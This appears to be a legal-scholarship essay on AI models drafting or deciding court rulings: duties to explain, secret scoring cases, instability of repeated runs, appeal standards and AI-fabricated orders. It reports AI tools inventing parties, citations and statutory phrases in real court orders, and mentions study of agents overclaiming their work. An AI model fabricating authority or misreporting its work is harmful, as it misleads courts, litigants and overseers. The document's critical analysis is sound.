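Some duties to explain can be met without giving the real grounds for a decision. A court usually meets its duty to give reasons if the reasons are sound, however they were produced. Article 15 of the GDPR, by contrast, requires a description of the procedure actually used. The description must be simple enough for the person concerned to follow, so a printout of every multiplication the system performed would not comply.

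A description of a model's reasons for a ruling can be true even though the model consists entirely of numbers. A spreadsheet that calculates 14 months of unpaid rent only manipulates ones and zeros, but it still multiplies the monthly rent by 14. Anyone can check this by doubling the rent and seeing whether the total doubles. Similarly, if the model ruled for the landlord because the tenant had no proof, adding proof should tend to change the ruling, and changing the landlord's name should not. Whether the model behaves this way is a question of fact, which can't be answered just by pointing out that the model is made of numbers.

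Volokh's comparison with the human brain supports this point. Nobody can read a judge's reasons from their neurons, yet we don't conclude that judges have no reasons. But the comparison doesn't give us grounds to believe what a model writes about itself. The Canadian presumption that a judge's reasons are genuine rests on the judge's oath, and a model takes no oath. People also know from their own experience what it is like to be persuaded by a lack of proof, but they have no experience of being a language model.

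The argument therefore proves less than it seems to. A model's opinion might state the real grounds for its decision, but nobody can tell from the opinion alone whether it does. A court that owes the tenant a true account of those grounds needs other evidence of what they were.

### Secrecy and complexity

Rubel, Castro and Pham point out in *What we informationally owe each other* that automated systems can be opaque because they are complex, protected by a patent or trade secret, or deliberately obscured. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* adds that people may lack the expertise to understand a system that specialists can follow.

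These problems need different remedies. If the company behind the court's model refuses to reveal the instructions it adds to every file, a judge can order it to disclose them, and the tenant may learn what he needs to know from a single sentence. If the company hands over all of the model's internal numbers, the tenant still won't know why he lost. A secret system can also be very simple. The two best-known American cases on undisclosed scoring systems were mainly about secrecy, so they only partly answer the question for language models.

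### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis challenged the use of a risk score at his sentencing. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with three scores from a program called COMPAS, each from one to ten, and all three put Loomis at high risk. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

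Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept secret how it weighted the factors. Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking whether the scores were accurate. The court answered that he could check much of what went into the scores. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 arrests, and he could correct mistakes or argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

To check a program's assessment, a person needs to know how it used the inputs as well as whether they were correct. Suppose a program rates a landlord's claim at eight out of ten and lists a nine-year-old carpet, a stain and no photographs. The tenant can confirm all of this and still not know whether the carpet's age counted for him, against him or not at all. In *Loomis*, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used the defendant's sex. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while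 the state thought it only compared men with other men. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores under several conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report must carry written warnings, for example that the weighting is secret and that nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population. The sentencing judge in Loomis's case had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the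 court concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

The court found that nobody has to explain the system's score as long as a human judge has sufficient reasons without it. It did not find that an opaque system can explain a decision. The court's reasoning could cover an AI-drafted ruling by a judge who has thought about the case, but not an AI-rendered ruling, which has no reasons other than the system's. The safeguard also depends on the judge's own statement, made after the defendant complained, that the score made no difference. Part of the sentence rested on a number that nobody in the courtroom could explain if that statement was wrong, and the score was unnecessary if it was right.

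### Secret teacher ratings in Houston

Teachers had more success in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from their students' test results. The program compared the students' progress with the state average, divided the difference by its standard error and sorted teachers into five groups. A score of −2.01 put a teacher in the lowest group and a score of −1.99 in the group above, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated as ineffective.

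SAS kept its formulas and code secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores. Even the teachers' expert, who had much more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's scores.

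The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeal court overturned the dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. A general description of the laboratory's methods was not enough for the controllers, and the judge thought the teachers likewise needed more than a general description of the scoring. If a public body cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The judge did not suggest that SAS should have to publish its secrets.

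The judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial but did not decide it. The two sides settled that October, as Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. According to a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

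The different outcomes make sense given how much each score mattered. The Houston judge described *Loomis* as a case about a factor that did not determine the result, and did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore a score that the district itself used to identify bad teachers. A model that decides deposit disputes alone is much closer to the Houston program.

However, the teachers had only established a plausible right to check the calculation. The judge treated a score as accurate if SAS had followed its own method correctly with the right data. The teachers also argued that the scores were too poor a measure of good teaching to be rational, but they lost on that point because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". For a language model, a right to check the calculation might be easy to grant but not very useful. An expert with the model, the file and the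 exact settings might be able to reproduce the deposit ruling word for word, but the tenant would learn only that the court had run the program correctly, not why the landlord won.

### What each method would tell the tenant

The court's easiest response is to send the tenant the model's written opinion. Suppose it states that he had to prove where the stain came from and did not. He can look up who bears the burden of proof and appeal if the model got it wrong, but he can't tell whether this rule decided his case, because models' explanations often omit something that changed their answer.

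The court could also tell the tenant which different facts would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2018, partly because they do not require anyone to look inside the system. In the deposit case, the court might add a photograph that shows the stain on the day the tenant moved in, and run the file again. If the landlord won 92 of 100 runs without the photograph and wins 11 of 100 with it, the court can truthfully say that the photograph would probably have changed the result. The court learns this by testing how the system behaves, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation of its own decision. Such tests can also reveal an improper ground, for example that the tenant would have won if his papers had come first in the prompt.

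But someone has to choose which changes to test. If the file contains 12 facts that could each be true or false, there are 2<sup>12</sup> − 1 = 4,095 ways to alter it. An operator who wants the system to look good can report the effect of the photograph and omit the effect of the order of the papers. The tenant would also need a separate legal argument to show that the photograph ought to matter.

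Feature rankings score each part of the input by its influence on the output. In the deposit case, the word "stain" might rank first, "carpet" second and "March" third. The tenant could hardly base an appeal on this, because an opinion for either side would discuss the stain. The ranking can also depend on the technique. Namazov and colleagues compared several techniques on human rights cases, and a different one did best on each of three measures: the model's confidence, its predictions from the selected words alone, and its predictions with those words removed. Such techniques often pick out broken fragments of text, which may help an engineer find a fault but are useless as reasons.

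Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her objection to explaining them is that an explanation which always agreed with the black box could replace it, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong. A court that took her advice might decide deposit cases with a points system:

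| Fact | Points for the landlord |
|---|---|
| Dated proof that the carpet was clean when the tenant moved in | +2 |
| Stain larger than a hand | +1 |
| Carpet more than seven years old | −1 |

The landlord keeps the deposit if the total is two points or more. For a large stain on a nine-year-old carpet with no proof of the carpet's earlier condition, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, so the tenant gets the money back. Anyone can check the sum, and it is a complete account of how the system got from the facts to the result.

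For some predictions, a simple system may be as good as a complicated one. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. Deciding a case is different, because the parties can raise issues that nobody foresaw, such as a leaking roof, which the table has no row for. Someone also still has to defend the number of points in each row.

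A court could combine the two approaches by using a language model to extract the facts from the file and then applying the points table to them. The tenant could then dispute a particular finding, such as the size of the stain, but whoever wrote the table would already have decided what counts as wear. Linna and Linna considered several techniques, including combinations of language models with explicit rules, and concluded that they solve some narrow problems but not tasks that require discretion and transparent, justifiable reasoning. They recommend using AI in simple cases first, which would suit a points system.

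Finally, the court could disclose the model's instructions, training data and test results. The instructions are probably the most useful because they are short and in ordinary language, while the training data of a large model is far too long for a litigant to read. If the instructions require tenants to prove where a stain came from, but the statute puts that burden on the landlord, every tenant who lost for lack of proof has a good ground of appeal.

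Test results can show how far to trust the system in a certain type of case. Suppose the model agreed with a panel of judges in 94% of 500 old deposit cases, but in only 70% of the 60 without photographs. A tenant without photographs would have a good argument for a human decision, but he still wouldn't know whether the model had made a mistake in his case.

### What decision-makers owe to the people they judge

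The choice between these methods depends partly on why people need explanations. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Vredenburgh bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their interests to those in power, plan their lives around the rules and contest mistakes. Vredenburgh thinks this ability matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot avoid them, and courts fit that description well.

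Vredenburgh thinks people are owed the relevant rules in general terms, the reasons for those rules and their application, and information about what they can do to get a better outcome. She does not think they are usually owed the decision-maker's motives. For example, an Australian program that sent people notices of welfare debts spread their yearly income evenly over the year, so a seasonal worker who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six seemed to earn 1,000 dollars every fortnight. Once campaigners had publicized this method, people could contest their notices without a detailed explanation of their own case.

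On this view, the tenant needs to know what rule the system applies to stains. The model's opinion can state one, but a single opinion doesn't show that the system generally follows it. If the next tenant wins on the same evidence, the stated rule didn't help anyone plan. When the stakes are high and a decision harms people or concerns something they are entitled to, Vredenburgh would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

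She would also provide free experts, because an explanation is of little use to someone who can't interpret it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several jobs that required a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on the test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognized possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family.

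General rules are less helpful when a mistake affects only one person. Campaigners could find the fault in the Australian program because it affected many people in the same way. If a model rules against the tenant because of an odd phrase in his letter, there may be no pattern for an expert to find. Testing the model with changed facts would help him more than a summary of its rules, but only if someone thought to change that phrase.

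In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue instead that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. These duties concern both what decision-makers know and what they do, and using an opaque system sometimes violates them. In the deposit case, the tenant could object that nobody at the court had properly considered his case. He could make this objection even if he never wanted an explanation, and a better explanation afterwards would not answer it. The court might reply that it tested the system carefully before using it, but that shows consideration for tenants in general and perhaps not for this one.

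### The case against relying on explanations

Some philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* distinguishes several versions of the right and rejects it for most cases and most kinds of explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes.

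The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a more practical objection in 2017. They argued that a right to an explanation is probably the wrong remedy, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. Such a right may also give the false impression that someone is keeping the system in check. They put more hope in outside certification and in duties on the organizations that build and use these systems, including a duty to assess the risks in advance.

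Their objection is persuasive for small disputes. Hardly any tenant in a 1,200-dollar case would pay an expert to test altered versions of the file. An auditor with access to 10,000 rulings could check once, for everyone, whether tenants lose more often when their papers come second. Vredenburgh's free experts would help with the cost, but they would need the same access.

Still, audits cannot replace reasons in a court. An appeal court reviews a particular ruling, and in a hard case, nobody can tell whether the outcome was right without considering the arguments for it. If the model applied the wrong burden of proof to the tenant, its 94% accuracy rate does not help him.

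### Which duties a model's opinion can satisfy

A model's opinion can satisfy a duty to give supporting reasons if the law allows a model to write it. Everything this duty requires is in the opinion or the case file, so the parties and the appeal court can check whether the opinion states the law correctly, deals with the important arguments and fits the evidence without understanding the model.

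The opinion alone cannot satisfy a duty to describe how the system actually reached its result, such as the one in Article 15 of the GDPR. The operator could add the system's instructions, an outline of the procedure and the results of tests in which the facts were changed. That may be enough for a regulator or court that accepts a general description. With today's language models, however, it would not establish every important cause of the ruling. With the points system, the operator could identify all of those causes, at least for the step from the facts to the result.

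An opinion also cannot defend a ruling once there is strong evidence that the reasons it gives are not the real ones. If the tenant shows that swapping the order of the papers reverses the ruling, the court cannot answer him by asking the same model for a better opinion. It would need test results that refute his evidence, or a human judge to decide the case again.

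## Different answers from the same model to the same case

The court's model might give different rulings on the same file. Suppose the tenant's expert submits the deposit file to the model 20 times, with identical instructions and settings. The tenant wins 14 times and the landlord six. The court ran the file only once, and that run happened to favour the landlord.

Stability is the share of repeated runs on identical input that return the most common answer. In this case,

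stability = 14 / 20 = 70%

With two possible results, stability can't fall below 50%. Differences in wording don't count, because two differently worded opinions can order the same payment.

### Why identical input can give different output

Some of the variation arises because the model picks each token partly by chance. A user may be able to remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, or by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Not every model offers both settings. Posner and Saran had to run GPT-5 at a temperature of 1.0 because users cannot change it.

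Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output, because the tokens' scores can vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. Such differences are usually too small to affect a model's choice of token. But if "damage" and "ordinary" have almost the same score, a rounding difference can determine which one the model chooses, and so change the rest of the opinion.

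In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order changes mainly because of batching. A provider's server processes several users' requests together, in groups whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may add the same numbers in a different order when the group size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still vary for a user whose request lands in different batches. The tenant's ruling could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

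Caching can also cause different answers, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces differences to it even when the server handles each request alone, without batching. A server can save its calculations for the start of a prompt, such as a court's standard instructions, and reuse them for the next file. Reusing them changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which can change the rounding.

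Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the system down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations and got 1,000 identical outputs from a small open model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this cut throughput, the amount of text the system can process in a given time, by about 61.5%, and the developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced the loss to about 34%. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) still described repeatable output as largely confined to debugging and verification. By August, *CoRun* (2026) had achieved it with 15–324% higher throughput than the earlier method. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduling and caching software must also behave consistently. A court can therefore get repeatable output if it runs its own model, but with a rented model it depends on what the provider offers.

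### Contradictory answers to hard legal questions

In 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested whether AI models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They used 500 questions from real appeals that had divided the judges. For each question, they gave the models the facts and the competing arguments and asked which side should win. They repeated every question 20 times with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all models from 2024, at a temperature of zero. The most stable model gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, and the other two did so for 43.0% and 50.4%. An expert reviewed some of the conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in them.

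A question counts as unstable in these percentages whether the runs split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10, so they don't show how often a single ruling would have gone the other way. Twenty runs can also miss instability. If a model gives the less common answer in 5% of runs, all 20 runs will agree about 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>).

The expert's 14 wins out of 20 likewise give only an estimate of the true share of runs that favour the tenant, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If it is 70%, a single run goes against the tenant 30% of the time. If the runs are also independent, two tenants with identical files would get different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

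### Newer models

When the law is clear, newer models can reach the same result very consistently in repeated runs of the same case, despite randomness in their choice of words. GPT-5 made no errors in 200 runs of Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, 25 for each of the eight versions of the case. If each run had even a 2% chance of error, a perfect record would occur less than 2% of the time.

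In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They sent 12 identical requests for each of 30 questions, and another 12 that kept the contract and the question the same but varied the surrounding questions or the requested answers.

| Model | Same answer to all 12 identical requests | Wrong all 12 times | Same answer when the request varied |
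|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 5 | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 2 | 22 of 30 |

Gemini was perfectly stable but still wrong on a sixth of the questions. The last column matters to courts because no two tenants submit identical files. A system that always gives the same answer to the same file might still treat two similar tenants differently because of how one phrased a letter. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) regard a method of legal interpretation as unreliable if small changes to the prompt or the system reverse its results. They compare such a method to a consumer survey with one respondent and improvised questions.

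In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three current models mark 15 Thai bar-exam answers with three different seeds at a temperature of zero. They measured each model's agreement across seeds on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. Marking an answer with an official solution at hand is easier than deciding an open case, so these scores probably overstate how consistent the models would be as judges.

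Outside law, researchers often use models to evaluate other AI systems. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) repeated 774 such evaluations eight times with Claude Opus 4.8, and the verdicts were unanimous in 91.1% of them. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at a temperature of zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the prompts, and the same chatbot won overall every time.

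An overall score can stay nearly the same while many individual results change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of individual outcomes changed when a test was rerun with nothing altered, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. The two systems it compared were almost equally good, which makes such changes more likely. Similarly, tenants in a court might win 60% of close deposit cases every month, even though rerunning the same cases would give many of those tenants a different result.

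Human judges also vary. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) matched similar bail cases and found that two judges made the same decision only about 50–60% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the cases, since two judges can't both make the live decision in one defendant's case. But lawyers can hold a judge to a view stated in an earlier opinion, whereas a model's answer in one run doesn't bind it in another.

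### Which run is the decision

Nothing in the 20 outputs marks one of them as the ruling. A court needs a rule for choosing it, for example that the first complete run after both sides have filed their papers is binding. Without such a rule, whoever operates the system can rerun it and keep the result they prefer. If the landlord wins 30% of runs, someone who tries five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>) of getting at least one output in the landlord's favor. A judge who asks for new drafts until one seems right can also select a preferred result, although the judge's own decision then settles which draft counts.

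The rule gives the ruling its legal force, but it doesn't explain why the tenant lost when most runs favoured him. If a statute settles the burden of proof, one set of opinions may be wrong, and the tenant can say so. The problem is harder when both opinions are legally sound. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that contradictory answers may all be viable when a question allows several legal approaches, and asks who would then decide which is best.

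In that situation, each opinion can justify its result as one the law permits, but can't justify choosing it over the other. An opinion that presents the landlord's victory as the only possible conclusion is also overstated, because the same model reached the opposite conclusion by equally sound reasoning. The file may explain why the tenant wins 70% of runs, but not why he lost this one, since the file was the same in all of them. A random choice or a rounding difference caused the loss, and that cause won't appear in any opinion.

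A defender of the model could plausibly say that any close case could be decided either way, and that a human judge might also have decided differently on another day. Nobody can rerun the judge to find out, but the tenant can read both of the model's opinions.

### Fixed seeds

With a fixed seed and a server that produces repeatable output, the model would give the tenant the same ruling every time. An expert can then check that the court issued what the model produced. If the court sets the seed before anyone sees a result, an operator also can't keep rerunning the case until the landlord wins. The court could, for instance, calculate the seed from the case number and keep a record of every run.

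The expert also needs the same model, which may no longer be available by the time the parties dispute the ruling. beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale* notes that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and that courts don't control the models used in the tools they build. A court that wants to reproduce old rulings should keep its own copy of the model and the software that runs it.

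Fixing the random seed makes a model's answer repeatable, but the seed has no bearing on the merits of the case. If the model finds for the tenant with seed 41 and for the landlord with seed 42, a court that always uses seed 42 will get the same result each time without having given a reason for it. A judge who decided the case by tossing a coin could do the same by recording the first toss and relying on it from then on.

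### Majority votes

A majority vote over several runs reduces the influence of chance. If each run independently favours the tenant 70% of the time, a majority of 11 runs favours him about 92% of the time. Two separate votes of 11 would still disagree in about 14% of cases. Voting helps least where the runs are most evenly divided. If the true share is 52%, a majority of 11 favours the tenant only about 55% of the time, and 101 runs raise this to only 66%.

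Taking a majority vote over repeated requests makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is right. When Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three identical requests, the accuracy of the three language models in the table changed by less than half a percentage point. Voting corrected some errors but replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, and it could not help with questions that a model got wrong every time.

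The court would also have to choose an opinion to publish. Suppose four of the 11 runs hold that the stain is ordinary wear, three hold that the landlord has not proved who caused it, and four favour the landlord. The tenant wins by seven to four, but no more than four runs agree on any one reason. Panels of human judges face this problem too, but they can discuss it and agree on shared grounds. Separate runs can't do this unless the court adds a step in which a model reads all 11 opinions and writes a new one. That opinion would be open to the same doubts about whether its reasons decided the case.

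### Published vote shares

A court could instead publish the split with the ruling. If both sides read that the tenant won 14 of 20 runs, they learn that the case was close for this model, which they could not tell from a confident opinion. The court could also send a case to a human judge whenever fewer than, say, 18 of 20 runs agree. This seems the most useful of the three remedies, because the court acts on the disagreement instead of hiding it.

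The 70% share measures how often the model decides for the tenant, not how likely the tenant is to be right. Gemini's unanimous answers, for example, were not all correct. A unanimous vote also does not prove that a case is easy. In the Thai study, three exam answers reached the right result without citing the decisive section of the code. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points out of 10 and the other two gave them between 6 and 8, and the marking rules allowed both readings. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 26 models, and none consistently took the strict reading. A court that relied on agreement between runs, or even between different models, could miss a respectable legal view that the models rarely adopt.

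Grimmelman and colleagues distinguish a method's reliability from whether it measures the right thing. Surveying breakfast-cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun would not be a good method even if the survey gave the same figure every time.

The court needs a reason that applies to other cases too, or its choice between the answers will be arbitrary. If the model's answers differ because the evidence about the stain is thin, the burden of proof may provide that reason. If they differ over the meaning of "wear", a human judge could choose a reading, defend it in an opinion and have the court add that opinion to every later prompt. The next tenant might still lose, but could then challenge the judge's reading.

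## Appeal and review of rulings written by AI

Suppose the court's AI model decides in the landlord's favor, and the tenant appeals. The tenant's chances depend partly on the standard of review, which is how much deference the appeal court gives to the original decision. Courts developed these standards for decisions by human judges, and some of the reasons for deferring to a human do not apply to a model.

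### Three standards of review

American federal appeal courts use three main standards of review. On a question of law, such as whether a statute makes the landlord prove the damage, the appeal court decides afresh (*de novo*) and gives the trial judge's answer no special weight. On a question of fact, such as whether the stain was there when the tenant moved in, it looks for clear error. If the evidence can plausibly support the finding, the appeal judges must uphold it, even if they would have found otherwise. The trial judge has discretion over some matters, such as whether to accept a photograph the tenant sends a week late. For these, the appeal court asks only whether the judge abused that discretion, for example by misunderstanding the law or making a choice no reasonable judge would make.

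Appeal judges decide legal questions afresh because they are at least as well placed as the trial judge to answer them. They usually sit in panels, have more time than a judge in the middle of a trial, and set the law for the courts below. On facts, they defer mainly because the trial judge saw the witnesses, while they have only a transcript. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, the US Supreme Court added that trial judges have experience in finding facts, and that repeating their work would take a lot of judges' time and probably add little accuracy. These two reasons apply even to findings based on documents alone. Appeal judges defer on discretionary choices because the law entrusted them to the trial judge, who knows the case and has to manage it.

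### Which grounds apply to a model

Appeal judges defer to a trial judge on facts mainly because the trial judge saw and heard the witnesses. That reason disappears when a model decides from the papers. In a tenancy dispute, for example, the appeal judges can read the same lease and letters. A court could give the model a video of the testimony, but the appeal judges could watch the same video. If a human judge heard the tenant and a model wrote the findings, the reason for deferring still applies, but only as far as the findings record what the judge thought. A remark that the tenant was evasive deserves no deference if the model added it and the judge skimmed past it.

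Test results could take the place of experience. If a model found facts as accurately as experienced judges in Volokh's proposed test, an appeal court would have some reason to trust its findings. That trust should depend on the type of case. If the model did much worse on old deposit cases without photographs, for example, the court should defer less to its findings in those cases.

Checking rulings only for clear error still saves judges' time if humans hear the appeals. Suppose the model decides 10,000 deposit cases a year and 500 losing parties appeal. If a judge needs three hours to decide a case afresh and one hour to check for clear error, deciding every appeal afresh takes an extra 1,000 hours, more than half of one judge's working year. This is a reason to keep appeals short, but it doesn't make the model's findings more likely to be true.

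Deference to an AI's discretionary choices is the hardest kind to defend. When a statute lets "the judge" decide whether to accept late evidence, a model has no authority to make that choice unless the legislature has granted it. Even with that authority, the model might accept the tenant's late photograph in one run and refuse it in the next. If both choices are reasonable, an appeal court reviewing for abuse of discretion would uphold whichever one the lower court happened to issue.

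An appeal court should therefore review a ruling made by an AI almost afresh, except perhaps on facts in the kinds of case where tests show that the model is reliable. If an AI only drafted the ruling and the judge actually decided the case, the court can defer as usual. But the court would need to know whether the judge decided it, and the written opinion is poor evidence of that.

### Review for adequate reasons

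In England and Canada, an appeal court can also set a decision aside because its reasons are inadequate. This power helps to catch wrong decisions only if it is harder to write adequate reasons for them than for right ones.

Suppose 90% of a judge's rulings are right, and all of those come with adequate reasons. The judge manages to write adequate reasons for only 70% of the wrong rulings, because the rest "won't write". Among the rulings with adequate reasons, the share that are right is

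0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 93%

Now suppose a model is equally accurate but can write adequate reasons for 98% of its wrong rulings. The share becomes

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 90%

which is what the appeal court would have guessed without reading the opinion. Review for adequate reasons catches 30% of the judge's wrong rulings and 2% of the model's.

The usual remedies also work less well. An English appeal court may ask a judge to clarify inadequate reasons, but a model can write the missing reasons in a minute, whatever the result. Fresh review of the law avoids this weakness because an opinion that puts the burden of proof on the wrong party is wrong however well it is written. The danger is greatest in close questions of fact and judgment, where an appeal court that defers may have little to judge by except the quality of the opinion.

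Appeal courts have not yet had to review a polished AI ruling of this kind. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found most of the AI errors that have led these courts to overturn decisions.

### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

In June 2025, teachers, students, parents and organizations challenged House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. On 20 July, federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law with a restraining order.

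The order contained many fabrications, as Robinson (2026) recounts in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It claimed, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programs because of the law. It cited declarations from four people who, in the appeal court's words, "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist". It also attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it: "race or sex stereotyping", "race or sex scapegoating", "critical race theory" and "institutional bias" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

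The state pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate's court took the order off the public docket and replaced it, without explanation, with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. When the state asked the court to restore the original alongside the new one, the court refused and called the mistakes "clerical". The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to another federal appeal court. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation the same month.

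In October 2025, Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the judge about the errors, and Wingate (2025) replied through the Administrative Office of the US Courts. According to Robinson, Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant". The draft had reached the docket without his chambers' usual review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight". He said he had since introduced a new plan for checking drafts.

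Wingate had meanwhile issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court decides the case. The state appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. It also asked for a new judge, partly because of the AI-assisted order, as Vance and Bose (2026) report in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*. At the hearing, one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

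On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to give the case to another judge "for all further proceedings". Reassignment is rare, and the panel found that the case met both of the circuit's tests for it. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the proceedings were "a botch job, to say the least". His opinion does not sanction Wingate or decide whether the law is constitutional, but it includes ten pages of instructions for the next judge on how to read the law and what legal rules to apply. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which contains the orders. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues. As of late October, the plaintiffs could still ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

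The decision is a weaker precedent on AI than the headlines suggest. The reported fabrications were in the restraining order and its replacement, but the appeal was about the later injunction. The panel also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions, so the case does not establish that invented material alone would have been enough to overturn the injunction. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* attributes the falsehoods to careless use of AI tools, but the panel did not determine which mistakes came from Perplexity. It relied on Wingate's own explanation, and Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law.

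The panel could examine the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Smith described the judges as "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that it had. The judges could recognize the errors because the order named people who did not appear in the file and quoted words that were not in the statute. If the clerk's draft had contained real parties, accurate quotations and a one-sided reading of the evidence, the state would have had no obvious sign that AI was involved.

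### Orders that lawyers drafted in Georgia

In many American state courts, judges commonly ask a lawyer to draft the order, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) points out. A judge who does not use AI can therefore still issue an order that AI wrote for the lawyer.

That is probably what happened in the Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). A husband had obtained a divorce after notifying his wife only through a published notice. She had moved to Texas, and asked the trial court to reopen the case because he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused, in an order that cited two non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. On appeal, 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's brief were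 invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases supported a request that the wife pay the costs of the appeal.

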